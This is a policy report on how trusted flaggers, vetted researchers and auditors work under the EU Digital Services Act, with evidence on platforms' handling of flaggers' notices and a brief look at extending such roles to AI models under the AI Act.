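# Trusted flaggers and vetted researchers under the EU Digital Services Act, and whether similar schemes could oversee AI models

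## The Digital Services Act, AI rules and the role of outsiders

The Digital Services Act (DSA), a regulation the European Union adopted in 2022, governs companies that carry, store or publish other people's content online, including social networks, marketplaces, app stores, search engines and web hosts. Most of it sets out these companies' duties to users and authorities, but a smaller part gives legal roles to outside organisations. Hotlines, charities and industry bodies can become trusted flaggers, and platforms must give priority to their reports of illegal content. Academics can become vetted researchers and obtain internal data from the largest services, and audit firms check each year whether those services comply with the DSA.

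AI developers fall under a separate EU law, the Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) of 2024, which created neither trusted flaggers nor vetted researchers. Whether AI law should include similar roles depends partly on how well they work under the DSA and partly on how closely an AI model resembles a platform.

### Why regulators turn to outsiders

Suppose a regulator suspects that a video app steers teenagers towards extreme dieting. The videos are public, but the company holds the records of who saw them, how often, and why the app's software picked them. Under the European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022), authorities can demand such data and make the company explain how its algorithms work, but they still need people who know what to ask for and can interpret the answer. The legislators acknowledged in the recitals, the explanatory passages at the front of the regulation, that failures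 by the largest services may be "particularly complex to identify and address". They therefore allowed the European Commission, the EU's executive, to call on vetted researchers, user associations, civil society groups and private-sector experts, and to appoint outside auditors to help it monitor compliance.

Staffing is also a problem. An official in Brussels is unlikely to recognise a slur in Maltese or a fake version of a regional medicine, while an organisation that deals with such things every day will spot them quickly. The legislators let the Commission charge the largest services a fee, partly to hire more staff, but no plausible number of hires would cover every language and every kind of illegal product.

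Before the DSA, outside research depended on companies choosing to share their data. The *FAQs* (2025) of the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency, a research unit of the Commission, describe the result as limited. *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Pierri, Araujo and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of what can go wrong. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, worked with about two dozen prominent academics on research around the 2020 US presidential election. A later study found that this research made Meta's platforms look better at curbing misinformation than they normally are, because it did not reveal temporary changes Meta had made to its algorithms for the election. One of Pierri's co-authors worked on that later study, so the criticism is not entirely independent. But the Meta project's official independent observer also concluded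 that research of this kind needs to be supported by regulation.

Even with a legal right to data, outsiders are at a disadvantage. Pierri and colleagues point out that platforms know what data they have and researchers do not, and that a university's legal office cannot match a platform's. AlgorithmWatch's *Researching Systemic Risks under the DSA* (2024), written from a civil society perspective, adds that outside researchers know too little about the risk assessment work others have already done to decide where their own effort would be most useful. Researchers and civil society groups both want more access, so they have an interest in making these complaints. Still, the companies' advantage in information is hard to dispute, and the legislators gave it as a reason for involving researchers.

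### Tiers, thresholds and enforcers

The DSA places more duties on services that spread information to the public, and further duties on the largest of them. Hosting services, such as web-hosting companies, store information at users' request and must let people report illegal content. A hosting service counts as an online platform if it also spreads that information to the public, as a social network or marketplace does. A newspaper with a comments section does not count, because the comments are a minor addition to the news it publishes. Online platforms must also run a complaints system and prioritise reports from trusted flaggers, although micro and small enterprises are exempt from most duties at this level. Search engines are a separate category.

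The top tier consists of very large online platforms and very large online search engines. The Commission designates a service as one of these if it has at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, roughly a tenth of the population. The count includes people who see a platform's content without having an account. Companies must publish their user figures at least every six months, and the Commission can rely on other information if they don't. The extra duties start four months after the Commission notifies the company of the designation. The Commission withdraws the designation if the service stays under the threshold for a full year.

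The European Commission's list of designated services, updated on 24 July 2026, had 25 current entries, from the pornography site XNXX with 45 million users to YouTube with 416.6 million. On 31 August the Commission added Reddit, Roblox and ChatGPT, bringing the total to 28. ChatGPT, which the Commission classed as a search engine, is the first AI chatbot to come under the DSA (Schumacher, 2026, *EU puts ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under stricter rules*). The three services must comply by January 2027, according to Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues*.

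The duty to give trusted flaggers priority covers online platforms, including many with far fewer than 45 million users, but not search engines. Yearly audits and data access for vetted researchers apply only to platforms and search engines in the top tier.

The Commission and national authorities share enforcement. Each member state has a Digital Services Coordinator, a national authority that supervises the services based in its country. Only the Commission enforces the extra duties of very large services. It shares enforcement of their other duties with the coordinator of establishment, the coordinator in the country where the company has its EU base. Once the Commission opens a case, that coordinator must leave the conduct in question to the Commission. The coordinators meet in the European Board for Digital Services, which the Commission chairs without a vote.

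Because many technology companies have their EU base in Ireland, the Irish coordinator, Coimisiún na Meán, was responsible for 16 of the 25 services on the July list. The Dutch coordinator was responsible for four. The coordinator in the country where a platform has its EU base decides which researchers may have its internal data, so a Portuguese university that wants data from TikTok needs a decision from the Irish coordinator.

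The Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover for breaching the DSA. By late July 2026 it had fined X €120 million, Temu €200 million and AliExpress €550 million.

### What the DSA means by systemic risk

The most open-ended duties of the top tier are in Articles 34 and 35. Under Article 34, a very large service must assess the "systemic risks" that come from its design, its functioning and the use people make of it. It has to do this at least once a year, and also before it launches any feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. The DSA does not define systemic risk in a sentence. It gives four categories:

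- the spread of illegal content;
- negative effects on fundamental rights, such as privacy, freedom of expression and the rights of the child;
- negative effects on civic discourse, elections and public security;
- negative effects relating to gender-based violence, public health, minors and people's physical and mental well-being.

The company weighs how severe and how probable each risk is. It must examine its recommendation algorithms, content moderation, advertising systems and data handling, as well as lawful material that adds to a risk. Legal videos praising starvation diets could therefore be part of a systemic risk, even though nobody could report any one of them as illegal. Article 35 requires the company to take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against the risks it has found. It might change the design of the service, retrain its moderators or work more closely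 with trusted flaggers.

A case against Meta shows how these duties work. On 3 December 2026 the European Commission accused the company of failing to protect Facebook and Instagram users from scam advertisements, some of which used AI-generated images of public figures to sell fake investments (*Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026). According to the Commission, the risk stayed largely unchanged through Meta's first four annual assessments, and Meta did too little to detect the fake accounts behind the advertisements. The Commission drew on Meta's own answers, published outside evidence, and complaints received through the Irish, Czech and Austrian coordinators. It did not say how much of the case rested on the outside material. The finding is preliminary and Meta can still reply, although the Commission opened the proceedings in April 2024.

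*The Politics of Risk in the Digital Services Act* criticises the four categories as broad and ambiguous, with room for a huge range of policy questions. Outsiders can therefore justify a research proposal on almost any serious social harm, but it is hard for them to show that a company has fallen short when nobody has fixed how much risk is too much. The Board must publish a yearly overview of the main risks and good ways to reduce them, which could eventually provide a standard for judging companies. *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures (2026)*, a critique of the Board's first overview, argues that it mostly compiles and describes what others had already produced.

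### Three jobs for outsiders

Independent scrutiny under the DSA covers three jobs that differ in who does them, what they can reveal and who pays.

One role for outsiders is to report individual harmful items. For example, a child-protection hotline finds an abuse image on a social network and sends the platform the image's exact address, and the platform decides what to do. Ordinary users can also report content, if the company makes it practical. CNA's *Meta avoids EU fine after pledge to make reporting illicit posts easier* (2026) quotes the EU's technology chief as saying that people would no longer need up to 20 clicks to flag illegal content.

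Outsiders can also study a whole system. A university team might ask a platform how many people had viewed certain posts before the company removed them, an example the legislators used. The public could use the answer to judge whether the platform removes posts early enough to matter, though not to settle anything about a particular post. The hotline could not learn this from its own reports, however many it sent.

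The third is to certify compliance. An audit firm checks a company's procedures and records against its legal duties and gives an opinion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". It might examine whether a platform actually prioritizes trusted flaggers' reports.

| | Reporting a single item | Studying a whole system | Certifying compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role in the DSA | Trusted flagger | Vetted researcher | Independent auditor |
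| Who appoints | Coordinator of the country where the flagger is established | Coordinator of the country where the platform has its EU base | The company under audit |
| Who pays | The flagger, from its own funds or grants | The researcher's institution or funder | The company under audit |
| What the outsider obtains | A prompt decision on each report | Non-public data for one stated project | Access to all relevant data and premises, and answers to questions |
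| What the company must do | Decide with priority; it may decide to leave the item up | Provide the data in the time set, or propose an alternative for the coordinator to rule on | Cooperate, then follow the auditor's recommendations or justify not doing so |

The DSA requires trusted flaggers to be independent of platforms and vetted researchers to be independent of commercial interests, but it sets aside no funds for either. Pierri and colleagues describe the resulting circular problem for academics, who often need data to win a grant and need a grant to get through the application for data. Auditors have a reliable income, but it comes from the companies they audit.

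None of these outsiders can order a company to change anything. A trusted flagger who gets no response or a researcher who gets no data has to turn to a coordinator or the Commission, so the value of each role depends on whether those authorities are willing to act.

### AI models and the AI Act

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) defines a general-purpose AI model as one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that developers can build into many different products. The models behind ChatGPT are examples. ChatGPT itself is a product with an interface, accounts and users, while the models inside it can also run in other companies' software.

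The AI Act bans some uses of AI, puts strict requirements on others it treats as high-risk, such as certain uses in hiring, and sets separate duties for developers of general-purpose models. National authorities supervise most AI products, and the AI Office, part of the Commission, supervises general-purpose models. The rules for those models have applied since 2 August 2025, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union*.

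The AI Act also uses the term "systemic risk", but defines it as a risk specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. The risk must also have a significant effect on the EU market, either through the model's reach or through actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and it must be able to spread at scale as other companies build on the model. The DSA thus starts from the size of a service's audience, while the AI Act starts from what a model can do. A crude recommendation algorithm with 60 million European users falls under the DSA's risk rules but not the AI Act's. The reverse is true of a highly capable model that only a few thousand laboratories use.

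Some products fall between the two laws or under both. Pierri and colleagues argued in December 2025 that large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, already met the DSA's criteria and that leaving them out was a blind spot. The designation of ChatGPT eight months later partly addressed their concern, but it covers only that service, not the same models in other products.

Could the law give civil society a standing toward AI models comparable to the one it has toward platforms? Standing here means that a public authority recognises the outsider, the company has to respond, and someone can penalise the company if it does not. The argument for trying is much the same as for platforms, because AI developers also hold most of the evidence about their own products. But there is less similarity in what outsiders would examine. A post stays at one address, where whoever receives a report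 can look at it. A chatbot writes a new answer for each user and may answer differently the next time, so its developer has no single item to delete. Platform researchers ask for view counts and recommendation logs, while someone studying a model may need its training data, the developer's unpublished test results or a copy of the model itself.

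## How an organisation becomes a trusted flagger and what the status does

Platforms gave priority to some outsiders' reports long before the DSA required it. Van de Kerkhof (2025), in *Article 22 Digital Services Act*, describes this as a voluntary arrangement between two parties, in which a platform gave an organisation whose judgement it trusted a faster way to report illegal or harmful content. The European Commission's *Study supporting the implementation of the trusted flaggers mechanism* (2026) used interviews and desk research to find 47 such schemes, of which platforms ran 31, civil society organisations 12 and government bodies four, according to Radel-Cormann (2026), in *Publication of a study on trusted flaggers and Commission's draft guidelines*.

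YouTube's Priority Flagger Program and Meta's Trusted Partner Programme accept organisations with expertise in any policy area, and JeuxVideo.com, a French gaming site, also has a scheme. Many of the 47 concentrate on particular subjects, most often intellectual property, the protection of minors and online violence, including violence against women. Radel-Cormann reports that organisations often got in because of their reputation, which favours groups a platform already knows. The platform also sets the terms, because the arrangement is voluntary.

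Under Article 22 of the DSA, a public authority chooses the flaggers, and platforms are legally required to prioritise their reports. The article covers only content that the flagger considers illegal, whereas voluntary partners can also report lawful posts that break a platform's own rules. Voluntary schemes can continue, and in 2026 the Commission proposed allowing platforms to let voluntary partners use the same reporting channels, provided this did not slow down the official flaggers.

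### Applying for the status

Any organisation established in the EU can apply, but individuals cannot. The organisation applies to the Digital Services Coordinator of its own country, even if the platforms it wants to report to are based elsewhere. Coimisiún na Meán, the Irish coordinator, has named charities, trade associations, trade unions, fact-checkers and "non-regulatory public entities" as possible applicants. It has also accepted the Central Bank of Ireland, even though the bank regulates financial firms.

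The applicant has to show that it:

- has particular expertise and competence in detecting, identifying and notifying illegal content;
- is independent from any provider of online platforms;
- submits notices diligently, accurately and objectively.

It has to keep meeting these conditions afterwards, as the application guide from Coimisiún na Meán (2024) makes clear.

The legislators did not explain how a coordinator should test any of this. The European Commission gave its own reading in its *Draft Commission guidelines on trusted flaggers* (2026), released on 29 May 2026. It took comments until 10 July and planned to adopt a final text in the second half of the year (European Commission, *Targeted consultation*, 2026). The guidelines were still a draft on 18 November, according to Jahangir's *EU Border Agency Frontex Tests the Limits of Europe's Trusted Flagger Rules* (2026), and no final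 version appears to have followed by early December. The Commission must consult the European Board for Digital Services before adopting one, but the Board's summary of its 19 November meeting (2026) covers scams and election guidelines without mentioning trusted flaggers.

The guidelines will not be legally binding even once they are final, but BVDW (2026), a German association of digital companies, expects regulators and auditors to treat them as a benchmark. That is why it and others argued over the details.

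**Expertise.** An applicant can show expertise through its methods and technical tools, including automated ones if people oversee them. The consumer group Euroconsumers (2026) wants coordinators to give weight to everyday work too, such as handling complaints from fraud victims. The coordinator records the organisation's areas of expertise, and platforms must prioritise its notices only within those areas. The European Commission's *Trusted flaggers under the Digital Services Act (DSA)* lists one area, animal welfare, for the French branch of the animal charity IFAW, and eight, from illegal products to violence, for the French child-protection organisation e-Enfance.

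**Independence.** Many experienced hotlines have worked with platforms for years, and some take money from them. The Commission's draft describes such funding as "not, in itself, incompatible" with independence. eco's *Position Paper on the Commission Draft Guidelines on the trusted flagger mechanism* (2026) supports this, arguing that a stricter rule would shut out well-established child-protection hotlines. eco, a German internet industry association, runs a hotline itself and so has an interest in the outcome.

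Four legal scholars at the university in Košice, Slovakia, are more doubtful. In *Response to the Targeted public consultation on the Guidelines*, Rudohradská, Bachňáková Rózenfeldová and colleagues (2026) point out that the draft does not specify how much platform money is acceptable, and they question whether the DSA's wording allows any such leeway. A hotline that gets a twentieth of its budget from Google is in a different position from one that gets most of its budget there, and the draft leaves each coordinator to decide how much is too much. Euroconsumers would like coordinators to ask for funding details only when they have concrete grounds for doubt, but a coordinator may need those details to find the grounds.

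**Diligence, accuracy and objectivity.** The Commission wants coordinators to look harder at applicants that have no public-interest mission and whose commercial interests could affect their reporting. A coordinator might compare such a company's accuracy rate with those of other flaggers in the same field. BVDW objects that Article 22 does not distinguish between commercial and non-profit applicants. A security firm that reports phishing sites for its clients has good reason to be accurate, according to eco, because false alarms would damage its standing with clients and platforms.

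That may be true of many firms, but a firm paid for each item removed has a reason to report doubtful cases too. Accuracy and objectivity are already legal conditions, so checking them more closely when there is a particular reason for doubt hardly adds a new one.

The draft also includes a common application form, and coordinators should not demand more evidence than they need. They may take applications out of order to fill gaps in expertise. Waiting times vary by country. According to eco, some coordinators have made several awards within months of receiving applications, while others have large backlogs and no published timetable. Rudohradská and colleagues note that the draft sets no deadline for a decision and gives applicants no right to correct a faulty application, to receive reasons or to have a refusal reviewed.

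### What the platform has to do

The status is valid throughout the EU. A flagger that the Finnish coordinator has approved can report to a platform based in Ireland or the Netherlands, and the platform must treat its notices like those of an Irish or Dutch flagger.

The law on what is illegal is less uniform, because the DSA contains no list of illegal content and relies on other EU laws and the laws of each member state. One French flagger, an addiction charity, has a contact address named after the Évin law, which restricts alcohol advertising in France. An advertisement that breaks that law may be legal in a neighbouring country. The Košice scholars therefore want every notice to name the country and legal provision concerned, so that the platform can decide whether to block the item in one country or everywhere. The *Joint submission from Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) and ARTICLE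 19* (2026), by two organisations that campaign for free expression, similarly warns that a notice showing content to be obviously illegal under one country's law does not settle whether it is illegal under another's.

Platforms must decide on trusted flaggers' notices "without undue delay", but the DSA doesn't set a limit in hours or days. In its draft, the Commission suggests that a platform should on average handle these notices faster than other notices about the same type of illegal content. BVDW would prefer the median, because a few complicated cases can distort an average. This change is sensible, and the DSA already requires platforms to publish median times for acting on notices.

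Under the draft, platforms should deal with the most severe and urgent reports first, even when they do not come from a trusted flagger. A trusted flagger's notice about counterfeit trainers can therefore wait while moderators look at an ordinary user's report of a death threat.

Article 19 of the DSA also exempts micro and small enterprises from having to give trusted flaggers' notices priority. Under the EU's definition, these companies have fewer than 50 staff and an annual turnover or balance sheet of no more than €10 million. They must still accept notices from anyone and decide on them carefully. The exemption ends if the Commission designates the platform as very large. BVDW reports that some medium-sized platforms have received very few trusted flagger notices and others none, so the priority duty has had little effect on many of them so far.

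The draft guidelines are most detailed on technical arrangements. The Commission recommends that platforms:

- check a flagger's identity when it registers and when it sends notices, for example with two-factor authentication;
- provide a staffed contact point and dedicated channels for trusted flaggers;
- offer an API, a connection through which a flagger's software can submit notices in bulk and retrieve information about them.

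Both German industry associations object to much of this. They argue that trusted flaggers can use the ordinary reporting mechanism and that nothing in the DSA obliges a platform to build a separate one. BVDW adds that Article 22 authorises the Commission to issue guidelines on awarding, suspending and revoking the status, but does not mention guidelines on how platforms process notices. The text of the article supports BVDW. Because the guidelines are not binding, the Commission can still recommend an API, but a platform that gives trusted flaggers' notices priority without one would have a strong defence.

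The Commission keeps a public database of trusted flaggers, but it has no duty to alert platforms when a coordinator adds one. BVDW complains that platforms cannot tell whether their own duty begins when the status is awarded or when the flagger is entered in the database.

The platform alone decides whether an item reported by a trusted flagger is illegal, and a notice does not oblige it to remove the item. Free-expression groups worry that platforms will not examine these notices carefully enough.

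### One notice from start to finish

The Central Bank of Ireland has been a trusted flagger for scams and fraud since 2 April 2025. Suppose its staff find a Facebook advertisement in which an AI-generated image of a government minister recommends an investment firm that is not authorised to do business in Ireland.

The bank reports the advertisement through the mechanism that Article 16 obliges hosting services to offer everyone. Its notice should contain:

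- an explanation of why the advertisement is illegal, in this case that the firm is selling investments without authorisation and that the minister's endorsement is fake;
- the exact web address, and any further details Meta needs to find the advertisement;
- the bank's name and email address;
- a statement that the bank believes in good faith that the notice is accurate and complete.

Meta has to confirm that it received the notice, move it ahead of ordinary scam reports and make a decision. A reviewer could check the firm's name against the public register of authorised firms. Meta must then tell the bank what it decided, whether it used automated tools, and how the bank can challenge the decision.

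Meta has reason to take the notice seriously because it could become liable for the content. A hosting company is generally not liable for illegal content that it does not know about. It can lose this protection for a particular item if it fails to act quickly after receiving a notice from which a diligent company could recognise the illegality without a detailed legal examination. A well-documented notice from a central bank will often meet that standard, but so will an equally clear one from an ordinary user. The bank's status affects how soon Meta looks at the notice, but not the legal test.

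If Meta removes the advertisement, Article 17 normally requires it to send the advertiser a statement of reasons. The statement sets out the facts and legal ground for the decision, whether it followed a notice, and how to contest it. The Commission's draft recommends that Meta also disclose when the notice came from a trusted flagger. Meta does not have to send a statement if it lacks the advertiser's contact details or if the content is deceptive, commercial and posted in high volumes. A fraud ring that runs hundreds of copies through fake accounts would probably receive no explanation.

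The right to contest a removal matters most when the flagger is wrong. Suppose the advertiser is an authorised firm with a name very similar to a fraudster's, and the minister really did appear at its launch. The firm has at least six months to complain to Meta for free, and Meta cannot leave the decision entirely to automated tools. The firm can also take the dispute to an independent settlement body certified by a coordinator. The body normally has 90 days to decide, and its decision does not bind Meta. The firm can also go to court without trying the other routes first.

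Meta might instead leave the advertisement up, for example because it thinks the firm is authorised in another member state and may lawfully serve Irish customers. The bank can then use the same complaints system and settlement bodies as the advertiser. Trusted flagger status gives it no other way to force Meta to remove the advertisement, though it may have separate powers as a financial regulator.

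Meta's pledge to make it easier to report illegal content on Facebook and Instagram also covers the complaints system. The European Commission made the pledge legally binding on 30 November 2026, and Meta has four months to carry it out, according to the Commission's *Commission accepts Meta's commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*.

Even a successful notice covers only the items it identifies. If the fraudsters re-upload the advertisement from another account, the bank may have to report it again unless Meta finds the copy itself. On a small exempt platform, the bank's notice would go into the ordinary queue, and neither side would have a legal right to file an internal complaint.

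### Reporting back and losing the status

A trusted flagger must publish a report on its notices at least once a year. The report must give the number of notices sent to each company, the types of content involved and the action the companies took, and explain how the flagger stays independent from platforms. The Commission's draft guidelines include a much more detailed template. According to the Global Network Initiative's *GNI Submission on the Draft Commission Guidelines on Trusted Flaggers*, a flagger would record for each notice which law it relied on, whether the platform disputed the notice and what the platform did.

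Rudohradská and colleagues go further and propose that flaggers publish anonymised examples with their legal reasoning. Counts alone would reveal little about hate speech, for example, where it is hard to decide which posts are illegal.

All this is a lot of record-keeping for a small charity, so the draft encourages platforms to let flaggers look up the outcomes of their earlier notices, preferably through an API. BVDW complains that this shifts the flaggers' reporting work onto platforms. But platforms already have to tell whoever sent a notice what they decided, so the change would mostly save flaggers from collecting those decisions one message at a time.

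A flagger that sends poor notices can lose its status. If a platform has information that a flagger has submitted a "significant number" of imprecise, inaccurate or poorly supported notices, it must send this to the coordinator that awarded the status, with an explanation and supporting documents. Successful complaints from users can be part of the evidence, so if Meta reinstated the authorised firm's advertisement, that would count against the central bank. If the coordinator finds legitimate reasons to investigate, it must suspend the status during the investigation.

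Neither the DSA nor the draft specifies how many bad notices count as a significant number. Rudohradská and colleagues suggest setting the threshold as a percentage of all the notices a flagger sends. They also see a conflict of interest, because the platform judges the accuracy of notices that may expose failures in its own moderation. eco, by contrast, worries that the draft requires platforms to make too detailed an assessment before they report a flagger.

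The coordinator does not have to accept the platform's view, which limits the conflict of interest. But the flagger is suspended before any finding against it, and the only time limit is that the investigation must proceed "without undue delay". A hotline could therefore lose its priority for months because of a mistaken complaint. That is a good reason to ask platforms for solid evidence at the outset, even if it means more work for them.

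A coordinator can also investigate on its own initiative or after a tip from someone else, and Article 22 does not require a suspension in those cases. If the coordinator concludes that the organisation no longer meets the conditions, it must revoke the organisation's status after giving it a chance to respond. Euroconsumers asks that flaggers receive enough information and time to defend themselves, and that coordinators treat a first problem differently from repeated failures.

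Trusted flagger status has no fixed end date. The Global Network Initiative, which works on free expression and privacy in the technology sector, warns that an organisation could keep its privileged access long after it stops working in the field or changes its purpose. It recommends that flaggers reapply periodically and meet minimum standards for the quality of their notices. An organisation that loses the status can still report illegal content like anyone else, but platforms no longer have to prioritise its notices.

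## What trusted flaggers have done so far

The Finnish coordinator named the first trusted flagger, a copyright organisation, on 7 March 2024. In late May Finland was still the only country with one, as Jahangir, Vialle and Moses noted in *More Questions Than Flags* (2024). The total reached 46 at the end of October 2025 and 71 in late April 2026. By 6 November 2026 there were 90, in 22 of the 27 member states, according to Jahangir.

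Most trusted flaggers are private organisations, such as child-protection hotlines, consumer groups, fact-checkers, anti-discrimination groups and anti-piracy companies. Jahangir also counts a few public authorities, including financial supervisors in Ireland and three other countries. Hungary's coordinator, NMHH, runs the country's flagger itself, so platforms must take complaints about the hotline's notices to the same authority that sends them. NMHH says in its *Internet Hotline Annual Report 2025* (2025) that trusted flagger status has given its reports greater priority.

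Of the 71 organisations on the European Commission's list in April, 25 covered scams and fraud, 25 illegal speech, 23 intellectual property and 23 the protection of minors, with many working in several fields. Italy had ten flaggers and Germany four. Bulgaria, Croatia, Cyprus, Czechia, Poland and Spain had none. The number of countries with a flagger rose by only one before November, so at least one of Poland and Spain must still have had none. A flagger from another country may report a Spanish post, but it needs someone who knows Spanish and Spanish law.

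The Irish coordinator has since given trusted flagger status to a Jewish representative body, a music rights organisation and an internet hotline. Each received it for three years, according to Telecompaper's *Irish regulator awards Trusted Flagger status to three groups*, although the DSA sets no end date.

### Seven organisations describe the work

Sekwenz, Beadle and Parkin (2026), in *There is literally zero funding*, asked flaggers how the job works in practice. On 30 October 2025 they emailed all 46 organisations then on the list, once and without a reminder. Seven organisations, or 15%, took part, and eight of their staff gave interviews of about an hour. Two of the researchers coded the first three transcripts separately before all three grouped the results into six themes:

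- platforms obstruct or fragment flaggers' work;
- flaggers lack staff, money and training;
- coordination with regulators is uneven;
- platforms' incentives shape how they respond;
- it is often hard to tell what is illegal;
- public records can misrepresent what flaggers do.

Seven people from five of the organisations then discussed the themes in a 90-minute online workshop, and nobody disputed any of them.

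Before it could send its first notice as a trusted flagger, one organisation spent six or seven months and more than 200 staff hours on its application. HateAid (2026), a Berlin organisation that supports people who face abuse online, waited eight months for trusted flagger status. Neither the German regulator nor the EU pays HateAid for its work in this role.

Most of the people Sekwenz and colleagues interviewed lacked dedicated funding for DSA work. One had no budget for it and did it on top of other duties, while at another organisation whoever had time did the work. A third knew of organisations that had not applied for trusted flagger status because the role was unpaid. Slovenia may become an exception, since its Digital Services Coordinator, AKOS, has prepared a first public call to co-fund flaggers.

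Trusted flagger status can also bring in more work than an organisation can handle. The French hotline Point de Contact received 122,317 reports from the public in 2025, almost three times as many as the year before, according to its *Rapport de Transparence 2025* (2026). The hotline attributes part of the rise to the visibility the status gave it. Its funding and staff did not grow nearly as fast, and its four lawyers processed 79,691 of the reports, leaving about a third untouched. Its member platforms, including Meta, Google and TikTok, supplied 12% of its budget. X ended its membership and financial support in 2026.

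Each platform takes notices in its own way, and some of the forms are awkward. An interviewee told Sekwenz and colleagues that Meta accepts only 20 links at a time, whereas flaggers used to email it complete reports. Another platform allows ten links, through a page that expires after an hour. A third asked a flagger to register with a personal phone number. At the workshop, participants compared ways around Meta's limit, such as typing extra links into a free-text box, but they worried that Meta would not record those links.

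HateAid also ran into limits in the platforms' reporting forms. YouTube's form for trusted flaggers covers whole channels and videos but not individual comments, so HateAid has to report comments through the form for ordinary users. The YouTube form allows 200 characters to explain why something is illegal, and TikTok's allows 400. One platform with a character limit told HateAid that it could not decide on some notices because the reasons were not clear enough.

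Interviewees also distrusted the record of their work in the Commission's public database, to which platforms must send their statements of reasons. When Sekwenz and colleagues showed them the database's figures on trusted flaggers, one thought that fewer than ten of their organisation's notices appeared there, although it had sent dozens.

Part of the gap may have an innocent explanation. The database covers only content that a platform restricted, so it leaves out rejected notices. Platforms also tend to check reported content against both the law and their own rules. Facebook removed 172 items after notices from HateAid, citing a breach of its own rules for 169 of them. One interviewee suspected that such removals obscure the flaggers' role. HateAid's figures make that plausible, but only the platforms' own records could confirm it.

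The study is limited because organisations with a grievance may have been more willing to talk, many participants had held the status for only a short time, and the researchers did not interview platforms or regulators. Neither coder found anything new after the fifth interview, which suggests that the seven organisations had similar experiences but is weak evidence about the other 39. Seven interviews with no comparison group cannot establish the paper's conclusion that the status makes platforms act faster and more often, so the flaggers' own figures matter more on this point.

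### What platforms did with the notices

e-Enfance's *Transparency Report 2025* (2026) covers 1,946 notices about content on online platforms. The association made a further 2,199 removal requests about private messages, where trusted flagger status has no effect. More than half of the notices went to TikTok, which removed 83% of what e-Enfance reported. The share was 43% on Snapchat, 35% on YouTube and 23% on X, even though X answered every notice. Some platforms dealt with notices within hours, while others took several weeks or never replied. e-Enfance itself needs 60 to 75 minutes on average to process a report.

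HateAid reported 420 items between 2 June and 31 December 2025, about half of them criminal insults under German law. Platforms removed 65% of the items and gave no decision on a quarter. When they decided whether an item was illegal, they agreed with HateAid 91% of the time. Facebook dealt with 73% of its notices in under 24 hours, and X sent most of its replies in less than an hour. HateAid filed 13 internal complaints about refusals and won two.

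Point de Contact has by far the highest overall removal rate, with 97% of 29,640 items removed. But 26,543 of its notices went to one company, the French web host OVHcloud, because networks of abusers were using an image site on its servers to share child abuse material. Excluding OVHcloud, the removal rate is 73%.

Only 715 of Point de Contact's notices, about one in forty, went to online platforms, which must give trusted flaggers' notices priority. The very large platforms removed 58% of the items reported to them, and the smaller ones removed 88%. Point de Contact blames X for much of the difference.

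Results on a single platform also vary a great deal from one flagger to another:

| Flagger | Main subject of its notices | Notices in 2025 | Removed from Facebook | Removed from Instagram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e-Enfance | Harm to minors and young adults | 1,946 | 30% | 56% of 326 |
| Point de Contact | Child abuse material and sexual violence | 29,640 | 70% of 44 | 83% of 54 |
| HateAid | Insults and intimate images | 420 (from June) | 95% of 182 | 89% of 18 |

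Some of this spread probably comes from how the organisations count removals. Point de Contact counts an item as removed if people in France can no longer open it, and HateAid's count includes 51 items that platforms blocked only in Germany. e-Enfance objects to national blocking as a substitute for removal and may not count it. The cases also differ. Posts that bully a teenager can look harmless to a moderator who does not know the background, whereas many of the insults HateAid reports are crude enough for anyone to recognise.

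None of these figures shows what would have happened without trusted flagger status. The closest baseline is HateAid's (2025) earlier test of users' rights under the DSA, which ran from April 2024 to July 2025. Very large platforms removed only about half of the illegal content HateAid reported in that test. When it reported content as a trusted flagger, the removal rate was about 81%, excluding pornography sites. But the two sets of notices may have differed in content and in the mix of platforms, so the whole improvement cannot be attributed to the status.

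*digiQ's 2025 Annual Hate Speech Monitoring report*, from INACH, compares special channels with ordinary notices more directly. Platforms removed over 85% of the illegal hate speech that digiQ, a Slovak organisation, reported through channels for expert organisations. When digiQ sent ordinary notices, Facebook took a median of 41 days to assess them, while TikTok took half an hour but left nearly 80% of the content up. This is good evidence that a special channel helps, but weaker evidence for the DSA's version of one, because digiQ did this work in 2025 and only became a trusted flagger in March 2026.

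### Clear-cut and contested content

Platforms can be expected to remove content more readily when it is clearly illegal, and Point de Contact's figures fit this. Very large platforms removed 88% of the child-protection material it reported to them, but only 50% of the illegal speech, which includes hate speech and the glorification of serious crimes. The same pattern appears at Facebook, which removed all five items of child sexual exploitation that Point de Contact reported, but only seven of the 13 items of hate speech.

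Copyright also seems to be one of the easier areas. An interviewee who reports infringements told Sekwenz and colleagues of a very high success rate and attributed it to copyright being more "black and white" than political content.

HateAid's results on Facebook are an exception. Most of what it reported there was abusive speech, and Facebook removed 95% of it. One reason may be that HateAid selects its cases carefully. About 85% of its notices concern people whose own rights the content violated, and a lawyer checks each item before HateAid reports it. Reports of hatred against a whole group can raise harder questions about context and intent.

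Clear law also does little good if platforms don't answer notices. HateAid sent pornography sites 103 notices about sexual deepfakes and intimate images published without consent, which are among the clearest kinds of illegal content. It received 16 replies. In 15 of those cases the site removed the material, so the main obstacle was getting sites to look at the notices.

The Danish Rights Alliance, a copyright flagger, has similar complaints about platforms in general. According to Piracy Monitor, the alliance's problems included a lack of feedback, long response times and low priority. The type of content therefore helps explain how often platforms agree with a notice, but it explains much less about how they receive and process it.

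### Early disorder or weak incentives

Some of the friction may come from the system still being new. Point de Contact contacted most of the large social networks on 14 April 2025, soon after it received trusted flagger status. YouTube confirmed access to a reporting channel the next day, TikTok after eight days, Facebook and Instagram after five weeks and Snapchat after six. eBay and Dailymotion contacted e-Enfance on their own initiative to say they had set up dedicated channels, which suggests they were not trying to keep flaggers out. Delays in confirming access should shrink as both sides get used to the process.

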